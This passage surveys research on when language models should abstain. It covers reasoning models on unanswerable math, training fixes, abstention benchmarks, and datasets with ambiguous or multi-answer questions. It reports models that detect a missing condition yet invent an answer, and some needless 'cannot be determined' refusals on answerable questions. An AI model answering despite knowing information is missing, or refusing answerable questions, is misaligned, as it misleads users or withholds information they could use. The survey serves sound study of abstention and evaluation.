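A system prompt, a set of general instructions placed before the user's question, raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a large loss of precision. The instructions were to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification if the question was unclear or made incorrect assumptions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

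### Noticing a missing condition and answering anyway

s1.1's reasoning about the ladder suggests that a model can register that information is missing and still give an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for this pattern in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), a dataset of competition problems with a condition deleted, blurred or made unrealistic. The prompt told the models not to make additional assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

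They sorted the responses into three types. The model either abstained correctly, invented the missing information and answered, or kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, which they call "cognitive fixation". One problem asks for the value of an expression that uses the symbol ⊗ without defining it. In one response, the model abstained because the symbol was undefined. In another, it noted that the problem might lack information, then kept returning to what the operation could mean.

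Liu and colleagues tested whether models had recognized that a question was unanswerable before failing on it. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. They also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high percentage of the explanations were correct. This second test is weaker evidence because the request reveals that something is wrong with the question.

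Like Lavi and colleagues, they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on the models' internal activations, in this case to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and in most cases exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the models contain information about solvability, but not that they use it when deciding what to answer. The probe may also partly detect what a model has already written, since a sentence such as "the problem doesn't specify the length" in the reasoning will affect later activations. The interruptions are better evidence that a model could have abstained, because they led models to abstain.

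Liu and colleagues' remedy runs the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning to estimate the probability that the problem is unsolvable. If the probability is above a threshold, the program inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to stop and write "I don't know" if anything is missing. It also allows the model to finish early. The table gives results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems from SUM.

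| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Solvable problems right, before | Solvable problems right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The "before" column shows that an instruction alone can have little effect, since these models were already allowed to write "I don't know". Larger models abstained more often in that column, which is further evidence that model size can matter.

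Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, so the remedy cannot have caused many abstentions on problems the models would otherwise have solved. On UMWP, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points. The inserted instruction was essential, because with early stopping alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B ran out of tokens less often but invented answers more often, 33.4% of the time instead of 27.8%.

### Results from 2026

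Newer work confirms that reasoning training can reduce abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families on samples from AbstentionBench and a set of math problems with a missing number. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse. The models could write up to 10,000 tokens and end their responses on their own, so inserted words such as "Final Answer:" cannot explain this result.

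The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people. In an online experiment, the 83 participants usually recognized which questions had no definite answer and spent about as long on them as on the others. The models tended to write more when they should have abstained, although they first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models detect missing information and how often they then abstain. They report that leading open and closed models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They also trained two open models on such questions, rewarding them for abstaining.

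| | Abstained before training | Noticed the gap after training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Both models still sometimes detected the gap but answered anyway, as Liu and colleagues had found. Assuming the models detected the gap whenever they abstained, the Qwen model missed it on 22.2% of the questions and detected it but answered anyway on 14.2%. For the DeepSeek model, the figures are 35.3% and 12.0%. Most of the failures that remained after this training therefore came from not detecting the gap.

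Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes a model label a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If the label is "unanswerable", the model must stop. To discourage needless abstention, the training subtracts a point when the model abstains on a solvable question. With this method, the models abstained almost every time they detected missing information.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping soon after they identified a gap. Abstention recall rose by at least 14.7 points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler penalty for length lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions also improved recall, but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

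The same kind of training can therefore weaken or improve abstention, depending on the questions it includes. The poor results in 2025 probably occurred because reasoning models were trained mainly on solvable problems and earned no reward for recognizing unsolvable ones. The models in these training experiments were fairly small, so how well the remedies work in the largest models is less certain.

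Some of the evidence on the newest commercial models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on BBQ. This test of social stereotypes is also part of AbstentionBench. One BBQ question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text also says which of them could not remember names.

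| Model | Correct when the answer is unknown | Correct when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% |

These models no longer have a problem with recall on this dataset, but they still get many of the answerable questions wrong, which recall doesn't measure. At least some of these errors are needless abstentions. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would confirm a stereotype.

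On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The number of correct answers minus incorrect ones was about the same for both models.

A language model needs different abilities to avoid wrong answers to answerable questions and to decline questions that have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that no single internal signal captured both abilities in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A model's ability to abstain when it doesn't know a fact is therefore weak evidence that it will notice when a question has no answer.

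Neither BBQ nor AA-Omniscience includes math problems with a missing condition, on which reasoning models did badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's recent model handles missing information by filling in routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. This describes intended behavior, and a test would need to include both kinds of gap to measure how often the model tells them apart.

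## What a single no-answer label leaves out

A benchmark with a single no-answer label gives a system the same credit for abstaining, whatever the reason a question has no answer. The reason matters to the person who asked, because they can look elsewhere for a fact the passage omits but would waste their time searching for an answer to a question that rests on a mistake.

### Why a question may have no answer

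In their survey of question-answering datasets, Rogers and colleagues call a question unanswerable if readers cannot answer it with all the information they have, and invalid if a person would reject it instead of trying to answer. They list ten invalid questions, each with a different problem. The table below uses four of them (about a wife, a driving license, the Civil War and physics) and adds examples of three other situations. The last column gives a reply that a helpful reader might make.

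| Situation | Example | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is silent | "Who discovered Y. pestis?", about a passage on the cause of the Black Death | Say that the passage doesn't name the discoverer, and suggest where to look |
| False presupposition | "Have you stopped beating your wife?" | Reject the assumption instead of answering yes or no |
| Underspecified question | "At what age can I get a driving license?" | Ask which country the person lives in |
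| Ambiguous question | "What is sugar made from?" | Give both the chemical elements and the plants |
| Experts disagree | "What was the cause of the US civil war?" | Describe the main explanations and the evidence for each |
| Nobody knows yet | "Can quantum mechanics and relativity be linked together?" | Say that the problem is unsolved, and describe the main attempts |
| The sources conflict | Two web pages give different minimum ages for the same license | Report both ages, with the source and date of each |

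The survey's other examples include a question about the angles of a triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 10 cm, which cannot exist, and a question with a language error that makes it impossible to understand.

The definition of an invalid question fits some of the examples poorly. Most people would respond to the question about the driving license by asking where the person lives, or by assuming the person meant the country they were both in, rather than rejecting the question.

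Davis sorts unanswerable questions about images in a similar way and suggests replies. If a photograph doesn't show the fact in question, the best reply is that it's impossible to tell, or "I can't judge" if someone with more knowledge might be able to. If someone asks about a woman's boots and she is wearing sandals, it is better to say she is wearing sandals, because that clears up the confusion. For gibberish, Davis recommends "What are you talking about?"

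These differences matter in VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken questions from blind and visually impaired people who used an app to ask about their surroundings. Davis reports that 28% of the questions are unanswerable, partly because many of the photographs are poor. A user who hears only "no answer" doesn't learn when taking another photograph might help.

The categories overlap, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe their own six kinds of question as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They offer a useful test for whether a passage omits the answer or nobody knows it, which is to imagine adding more information. A fuller passage could name the discoverer of Y. pestis, but added detail would not answer a question that nobody has solved.

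### Readings, sources and facts about the user

A little notation makes the differences clearer. It is the writer's own and does not come from the literature. For a given question, let a(r, s, u) be the answer that follows from

- r, one reading of the question,
- s, one source, such as a passage, and
- u, the relevant facts about the user.

If source s has no answer for reading r and user u, a(r, s, u) is blank. The set A contains the different answers found across all reasonable readings, all available sources and everything that might be true of the user.

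If A is empty, no combination of r, s and u yields an answer, and the no-answer label fits. If A contains two or more answers, the label is wrong, and the best response depends on which of r, s and u changes the answer when the other two stay the same.

The question "At what age can I get a driving license?" can illustrate every case, given suitable (and invented) sources.

| Case | What the sources state | Answers in A |
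|---|---|---|
| The passage is silent | How the driving test works, but no ages | none |
| False presupposition | The user's island bans cars and issues no licenses | none |
| Nobody knows yet | A new law will set the age, but parliament has not chosen it | none |
| Ambiguous question | 16 for a learner's license, 18 for a full one | 16 and 18 |
| Underspecified question | 17 in one country, 18 in another | 17 and 18 |
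| The sources conflict | One page gives 17 and another 18 for the same license in the same country | 17 and 18 |
| Experts disagree | Lawyers dispute whether a law that lowers the age from 18 to 17 covers foreign residents | 17 and 18 |

Three of these cases have the same two answers, 17 and 18, but need different responses. When the question leaves out the country, the user knows it, so the system can ask. When two web pages conflict, the user can't help, and the system should check which page is newer or look for an official one. When lawyers disagree, a newer page may not settle the matter, and the system should explain both positions. In the notation, a dispute between experts is also a conflict between sources, but the experts may all be well informed and up to date.

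In the ambiguous case, the user knows which license they meant, but the system has little need to ask because it can give both ages in one short sentence.

Abstaining is correct when A, the set of acceptable answers, is empty, but a bare no-answer label can still leave out useful information. If a user asks how old they must be to drive on an island without cars, they need to know that nobody can drive there at any age, and the source contains that information. If they ask about a law that is still pending, they would want to know that a decision is coming.

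A set with a single answer can also mislead. If the only passage covers Britain and gives 17, A contains only 17, because the combinations for other countries are blank. If a system answers "17" without mentioning Britain, someone in Germany could assume the number applies there.

The notation does not sharply separate questions with two readings from questions that leave out a fact. If a user asks about a "driving license" without saying whether it is for a car or a motorcycle, the question could count as either. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable, since an inventive reader can find a second reading of almost any question.

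*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has often answered a different question from the one it received. It may have invented a detail of what the user wanted, for instance. In the notation, the model has chosen a value for r or u without stating it. For example, a model might answer "16" because it assumes that the user lives in a particular American state.

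Davis's more general framework applies to any AI system. It starts with a set of reasonable inputs, each of which has at least one good output. The system will also accept inputs outside this set. A chess program, for example, will choose a move on a board where one side has several kings, although the rules of chess do not cover that position. The proper response to an input outside the set is "It's impossible to tell" or "The question is meaningless", but Davis notes that the framework can't distinguish between these two responses.

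The framework treats "I don't know" separately. A system should give this response when it has no confidence in any answer, or when the input is very unlike its training data. "I don't know" describes the system's own limits, whereas a(r, s, u) describes what follows from a source, whether or not any system finds it. If a benchmark accepts the same words for both, its scores don't distinguish a system that has detected a gap in the passage from one that is merely uncertain.

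### Datasets with finer labels

Several datasets make finer distinctions than "answerable" and "unanswerable". None of the four below covers all the situations in the first table.

QuAIL, a dataset of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts, adds a category between answerable and unanswerable questions. In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) wanted systems to decide whether the text answers a question, general knowledge allows a confident guess, or neither is enough.

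In one of the stories, a beast bites a hunter, whose companion then shoots him through the heart with an arrow. The text states that the beast's fur was black. It doesn't state how long the hunter took to die, but a reader can be confident that he died instantly and not a month later. The reader can't tell what happened to the body. Every question comes with the option "not enough information to answer this question", which is correct only for the question about the body.

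To measure agreement, the researchers gave 180 questions to two volunteers and compared their choices with those of the question writers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Type of question | All types mixed | Text-based and unanswerable only | World knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the text | 0.75 | 0.82 | |
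| Characters' beliefs | 0.62 | | 0.85 |
| How long an event lasted | 0.32 | | 0.37 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 | |
| All questions | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

People agreed well on unanswerable questions when all the other questions could be answered from the text. Agreement fell sharply when some of the other questions required a guess based on world knowledge. The researchers suggest that the volunteers treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable and refused to guess. This could explain the lower agreement on those questions, but not the much larger drop on unanswerable ones, where refusing to guess was correct. The volunteers must have guessed on at least some of the unanswerable questions.

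The 180 questions cover nine types, with only about 20 of each, so the figures for individual types are rough. But a second test with 180 reworded questions had nearly the same overall result (0.61), and agreement on unanswerable questions was again close to chance.

A high score on one label can be an accident of how a program works. The best system overall, based on BERT, chose the right option 55.9% of the time and scored 54.2% on unanswerable questions. The highest score on unanswerable questions, 65.9%, came from a crude program that averaged the meanings of all the words in the text and question and picked the most similar option. Its overall score was 22.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers suspect that the average of a long text is so vague that it most resembles the phrase "not enough information".

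*ReCO* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) contains 300,000 yes/no questions from Sogou, a Chinese search engine, each answered yes, no or uncertain. For each question, an annotator chose one of ten web pages and copied out the shortest passage that settled the question. One person asked whether it is all right to eat bananas after taking calcium tablets. According to the chosen passage, the pectin in bananas may react with calcium and cause stomach pain, so the answer is no.

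The ReCO dataset adds a third option to a yes/no test, which annotators were to use when the documents could not answer the question. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein call this option "maybe" and cite ReCO as support for a three-point scale of uncertainty, but it is a no-answer label, not a point halfway between yes and no.

Wang and colleagues had two people answer each test question independently and kept only the questions on which the two agreed. BERT's accuracy was 77.0% with the short passage and 65.3% with the longer text around it, while people reached 91.5% and 88.0%. These figures are a poor measure of abstention, because only about one question in ten has the third answer, and a system that never chose it could still score around 90%.

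ReCO can also lose information about conflicts between sources. Nearly half of the passages in a sample came from online forums, where answers to a health question may well differ. Annotators kept only one of the ten pages, so the dataset does not record whether the other nine agreed with it.

A yes/no question contains a candidate answer, so the response can distinguish a passage that contradicts the candidate from one that doesn't address it. *Yes, No or IDK* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2022) uses the example of Jane, a native of Los Angeles who married a lawyer from New York City. The answer to "Was Jane born in France?" is no. "Did Jane marry in New York City?" can't be answered from the text, which gives the lawyer's origin but not the place of the wedding. If the first question were "Where in France was Jane born?", a benchmark like SQuAD 2.0 would give both questions the same no-answer label.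 Yes, no and don't know correspond to a text entailing, contradicting or being neutral toward a statement.

Sulem and colleagues extended BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions from Google searches, by pairing half of its questions with passages from other questions. For each question, they chose the passage that shared the most nouns and verbs with it. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these pairs and found that 93% to 95% lacked an answer. They agreed on 97% of the training pairs and all of the development pairs. However, they also judged 33% to 63% of the pairs, depending on the set and the person, to be unrelated apart from the shared words, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

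The researchers trained a large BERT model with and without the new questions and report a sharp drop in accuracy.

| | Two answers | Three answers | Share of "don't know" in the three-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ development set | 72.9% | 33.6% | 33% |
| New test set of simple questions about events | 59.5% | 52.0% | 52% |

Sulem and colleagues conclude that the three-answer task is considerably harder, but the training may simply have failed. On both tests, the model's accuracy was almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "don't know" (last column). Accuracy rose to 43.3% and 54.9% when the model was first trained on sentence pairs, some contradictory and some not. Training first on SQuAD 2.0 gave 35.3% and 44.2%, so practice in abstaining on that benchmark helped little here.

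*SQuAD2-CR* (Lee, Hwang and Cho, 2020) labels why the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer. Three annotators classified 16,403 questions, about a third of the unanswerable ones in the training and development sets, and a program labeled the rest. The annotators voted on each label, and the researchers decided when all three chose different labels.

Rajpurkar and colleagues had separated questions with an impossible condition from other cases in which the passage implies no answer. Lee and colleagues merged the two categories into "no information" because the new annotators disagreed so often about the boundary between them, though their paper gives no overall measure of agreement.

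Readers can use the labels to see which questions a system fails on. The table shows the share of development questions with each cause and how often three systems correctly abstained.

| Cause | Share | DocQA with ELMo | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped | 36.1% | 58.5% | 72.5% | 88.2% |
| Antonym | 19.1% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Negation | 16.3% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| No information | 12.1% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 83.2% |
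| Number swapped | 8.2% | 59.4% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Mutual exclusion | 8.2% | 62.9% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

ALBERT's overall rate is 92.4%, but its rates for negation and missing information differ by 16 points. With negation, a single word can be enough to identify the label. Missing information was the most common problem in Asai and Choi's sample of real questions from TyDi QA.

Identifying why a question is unanswerable is harder than abstaining. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the cause, and its F1 was 72.7, compared with 37.6 for always choosing the most common cause. When they mixed in some answerable questions, a version of the classifier still recognized 97.9% of the negations but only 29.5% of the "no information" questions and 13.2% of the mutual exclusions. The classifier was based on an older and weaker system than ALBERT, so newer models would probably do better.

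These causes describe how somebody could have altered a question, which does not always show how best to reply. According to one passage, Peyton Manning is the oldest quarterback to have played in a Super Bowl, and the previous record holder, John Elway, was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. If someone asks which quarterback was 37 in that game, a helpful reader would say that Elway was 38. If someone asks for the youngest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, the label is "antonym", but the passage just doesn't contain the answer. Another question is about what the "UGSS" released, when the passage is about the USGS, the US Geological Survey. The label is "name swapped", though most people would assume a typing error and answer the question.

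A second set of labels is more useful for writing a reply. Lee and colleagues marked the words that make each question unanswerable, such as "1970" in a question about a definition that the passage dates to 1960. A system that could find these words could also tell the asker what to correct. The best model labeled 82.3% of words correctly but missed 36.7% of those that made a question unanswerable. The labels also cannot mark a word that was removed, such as "not".

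### The case for several readings and contradictory passages

Benchmark creators usually choose reference answers by majority vote, which discards evidence that a question is ambiguous. Suppose five annotators are asked the minimum age for a license, and the passage gives 16 for a learner's license and 18 for a full one. Three answer "18" and two answer "16". The reference answer becomes 18, and a system that answers 16 scores 0.

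A system that responds "16 for a learner's license and 18 for a full one" does little better. Its exact match is 0 and its F1 is 0.2, because only one of the response's nine words (excluding articles) is in the reference. SQuAD's method of accepting any of several reference answers would give full credit to either number alone, but the more helpful response would still score only 0.2.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, make the general point that choosing reference answers by majority vote ignores ambiguity in the answers. They suggest that scoring could account for this ambiguity, for example by using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates properties of each question, such as its difficulty.

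The same paper proposes asking one question about several slightly modified versions of a passage. One version might put the minimum age at 17 and another at 18. This would test whether a system revises its conclusion when the text changes, as a person does on learning something new. Each version describes a different situation and can have its own correct answer, so this is not a test of conflicting sources.

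Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein list presuppositions and kinds of ambiguity among the properties of questions that need more study. They mention several datasets that had begun to address ambiguity, and cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in *Natural Questions* are ambiguous. If that is right, a benchmark with one correct answer per question misrepresents a large share of the questions people type into a search engine.

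Neither paper proposes a benchmark that combines ambiguous questions with contradictory passages, which is an extension of their arguments. The idea of a label for several readings is much older. Sulem and colleagues point out that FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems from 1996, had the labels "yes", "no" and "don't know", and a fourth mainly for problems with more than one possible reading. Some newer datasets each concentrate on one part of a(r, s, u): AmbigQA on different readings, WikiContradict on conflicting sources, and ShARC on facts about the user.

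Free-text answers let evaluators test for the right kind of response, but evaluators do not always do so. When a question has a false premise, the judge model that Tsvilodub and colleagues used accepts either a correction or "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that". A model could therefore get a perfect score on those questions without correcting any of the premises.

The best reason to record why an answer is missing is that the cause determines what to do next. Davis imagines a robot that cannot answer a question about some people having a picnic. Depending on what is missing, it could move its camera, wait for them to stand up, or ask them. Similarly, a system that answers questions from text can search for another passage if the first lacks the answer, compare dates if two passages conflict, or ask the user which country they mean if the question doesn't specify one. Someone who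 knows only that the system abstained cannot tell whether it would have chosen the right next step.

### The case for keeping one label

A single no-answer label takes much less work to collect. SQuAD 2.0's workers deliberately wrote unanswerable questions, so labeling them took no extra work. To add causes, Lee and colleagues needed three people per question and still left two thirds of the questions to a program. Datasets with several readings or contradictory passages take even more work, because someone has to find all the readings or verify that two texts describe the same thing.

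People also agree more easily on a single label, at least in some conditions. The two researchers who checked the extended BoolQ almost always agreed, and QuAIL's volunteers reached an alpha of 0.83 when they only had to decide whether the text contained the answer. Asking for the reason leads to more disagreement, as Lee and colleagues' merged category shows, and Asai and Choi's team also had trouble agreeing on causes at first. But ease of agreement is less of an advantage for real queries, since annotators of *Natural Questions* often disagreed even on whether there was an answer.

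The label is also well defined for a single passage. An annotator only has to decide whether the text supports an answer, and the decision stays valid as long as the text does not change. The annotator has to look beyond the passage to establish that nobody knows the answer yet or that experts disagree, and that finding may be out of date a year later. Conflicts between sources cannot arise when there is only one passage. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein want more work on ambiguity, but they also call ambiguous questions problematic in a benchmark, because a score means little if the correct answer is uncertain.

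Finer labels do not necessarily prevent shortcuts either. Davis notes that the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, once asked students whether they had enough information to solve a problem. The examiners dropped these questions because coaching raised scores too easily. A system trained on six causes could likewise learn a superficial trick for each one, and the near-perfect results on negation suggest that this can happen.

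Most of these arguments are about cost and reliability. They support using a single label to test whether a system notices that a passage lacks an answer, but not to measure how helpful the system's response is. For example, a system that abstains when a passage gives one age for each of two countries withholds information the user could have used.

One compromise is to keep the label but also ask for a reason, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests on mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o write a short reference explanation for each unanswerable problem, so an evaluator can score the abstention and the explanation separately. This works well in mathematics, where someone introduced the flaw deliberately and knows what it is. For real questions, evaluators would first have to agree on why each one is unanswerable.

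## Datasets whose questions have several valid readings

The Google query "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two correct answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. A system that abstains or gives only one date leaves out correct information. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of the same name that requires both dates, each with the question rewritten to match. Unlike SQuAD 2.0, the benchmark provides no passage, so the system has to search Wikipedia or rely on what it has learned.

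### Finding every plausible answer

AmbigQA's 14,042 questions come from an open-domain version of *Natural Questions*, which keeps only queries for which at least one annotator found a short answer. Min and colleagues hired full-time crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Each worker was given a question and searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If there were several, the worker also rewrote the question for each one, changing as few words as possible, so that only that answer would be correct. The query above became one question about the Odeon Leicester Square and one about cinemas.

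Two workers did this independently for each development and test question. A third, the validator, saw both lists and the pages the workers had read, and could accept either list or combine the valid answers into a new one. In 37% of cases the two lists matched exactly and needed no validation. Training questions had one worker and no validator.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 items from the development set by type of ambiguity. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some items belong to more than one type.

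| What is ambiguous | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 39% | "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?" | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| A property | 27% | "How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2?" | 25 without a bonus episode, 26 with it |
| The person or thing | 23% | "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
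| The type of answer | 16% | "Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is?" | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| The time | 13% | "When does the new family guy season come out?" | A date for each of three seasons |
| Two questions in one | 3% | "Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement?" | Winston Churchill (prime minister), Victor Hope (viceroy) |

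Several answers were found for 51% of the questions in the development set, 56% in the test set and 47% in the training set. Min and colleagues suspect that the training figure is lower because a single worker missed some of the readings. If so, the measured rate of ambiguity depends partly on how thoroughly people look for it.

The difference between the development and test sets is also due to the number of annotators. Each original development question had one annotator and each test question had five, and a question qualified if any of them found a short answer. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding one, the question has a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 97% chance of entering the test set. The test set therefore contains more of the questions on which annotators disagree.

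The best system in 2020 retrieved 100 passages, ranked them, and wrote a list of answers from the top ones. Its F1 on the test set was 35.9 overall and 26.0 on questions with several answers. It usually gave too few answers. In a sample of 50 development questions, it gave partly correct responses to 20 questions with several answers, and 15 of those responses contained only one answer.

Another system tried to detect ambiguity using only the question. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Its rewrites of the questions often looked reasonable but did not match the facts. For example, it produced a question about where *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a 2012 film, was shot in 2017. People can notice many ambiguities only after reading about the subject.

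### Scoring a set of answers

AmbigQA compares the system's list of answers with the reference list. If the system gives m answers, the reference list has n, and k of the system's answers match, then precision is k/m, recall is k/n, and

F1 = 2k / (m + n)

This is the same F1 as for spans, but computed over whole answers instead of words. The table shows the scores for a question with two reference answers.

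| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both correct answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both, and one wrong answer | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both, and two wrong answers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both, and three wrong answers | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Both, and eight wrong answers | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Listing every possible answer is a bad strategy, but adding some uncertain ones can raise expected F1. Suppose a system has given m answers, k of them correct, to a question with n reference answers. If it adds an answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected F1 becomes 2(k + p) / (m + n + 1). This is an improvement if p is greater than k / (m + n), which is half the current F1. For example, a system that has given one correct answer to a question with two reference answers should add another if that answer has more than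 a one-in-three chance of being correct.

Some very different responses also receive the same score. One correct answer with no hint of a second reading scores 0.67, and so does a list of four answers of which two are false. The first may mislead a user who had the other reading in mind, and the second leaves the user to work out which answers are correct.

The full version of the task reduces this problem by also scoring the rewritten questions. Each correct answer earns credit only to the extent that its rewrite resembles the reference rewrite, so a bare list of names or dates scores poorly. Min and colleagues compare the words that the two rewrites add to or remove from the original question. If the question is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the reference rewrite changes "made" to "wrote", a system that adds "in 2012" instead gets no credit. The measure can give too little credit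 to a good rewrite that uses different words. The best system scored only 6.3 out of 100 on the test set. On the development set, it scored 19.2 even when it received the correct answers and only had to write the questions.

Both versions treat the reference list as complete, so if a system finds a valid reading that the annotators missed, the extra answer counts as wrong.

### Explaining the readings in a paragraph

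A list of answers doesn't always explain why there are several. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers because a revolution that year replaced one ruler with another. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) therefore asked trained annotators to write a paragraph for each of 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The paragraphs, which averaged 65 words, had to contain all the short answers and explain how they relate.

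A separate model, a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, answers each of AmbigQA's rewritten questions from the system's paragraph. Its average F1 on these questions is the paragraph's disambiguation score.

This score measures only recall, so a longer paragraph can raise it by covering more ground. A system that simply returned a retrieved passage, with an average of 197 words, scored 25.8. One that wrote a 63-word answer from a single passage scored 21.2, although human judges slightly preferred its answers overall. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore combine the score with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows the annotators' paragraphs:

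DR = √(disambiguation score × ROUGE-L)

A rambling paragraph tends to have a low ROUGE-L, and the square root of the product penalizes a system that does well on only one measure. The best system in 2022 had a DR of 33.7, compared with 61.8 for annotators who had seen AmbigQA's readings.

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, collected possible readings in advance. They had one model generate questions from all of Wikipedia and another model, also trained on SQuAD 2.0, discard those that the source passage did not answer, which left 127 million different questions. For example, a question about the home stadium of the Michigan Wolverines could refer to the football or the basketball team, which have different stadiums, and the database contains a separate question for each. Adding such questions to the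 system's input raised DR by 1.9 points.

### Ambiguity within a conversation

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built *Abg-CoQA* from CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a given passage. CoQA's questions are rarely ambiguous, so they showed annotators only the one or two turns before each question. To find questions likely to be ambiguous, they selected those that a model answered well with the whole conversation but badly with the shortened one. Annotators judged 994 of the resulting 8,615 questions (11.5%) ambiguous.

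In one conversation, several questions about a film role of Meryl Streep's are followed by "What did she do?" The answer could be that the character ran a coffee plantation and had an affair, or that Streep is an actress. In a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, 49% had unclear references like this one, 23% left the time unclear, 16% the type of answer, and 12% the event.

Some of the ambiguity this method creates would not arise in a real conversation, because people would remember the earlier turns. Annotators also often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous. When two people labeled the same 68 questions, their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

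Guo and colleagues defend the labels by comparing how closely people's answers matched. When three people answered questions labeled ambiguous, the average F1 between their answers was 65.3. When people also saw which reading was meant, it was 75.2. The two scores come from different questions, but they suggest that knowing the reading helped people agree. They also suggest that people often settled on the same reading without help, so many of these questions may have one reading that most people find natural.

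The best system tested on Abg-CoQA had an F1 of only 23.6 at detecting ambiguous questions. The dataset also includes a follow-up question for each ambiguous one, so it can be used to test dialogue.

### Several answers without ambiguity

Some questions have only one reading but several correct answers, such as "What are the renewable energy sources?", which calls for a list. For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) collected 2,042 such questions, including one about the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. They adapted most from existing datasets with the help of GPT-4, removed ambiguous ones, and checked the answers themselves.

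The distinction matters for systems that try to detect ambiguity by sampling several responses and checking whether the answers differ. Such a system may mistake the three judges for three readings of the question and ask the user which one they meant.

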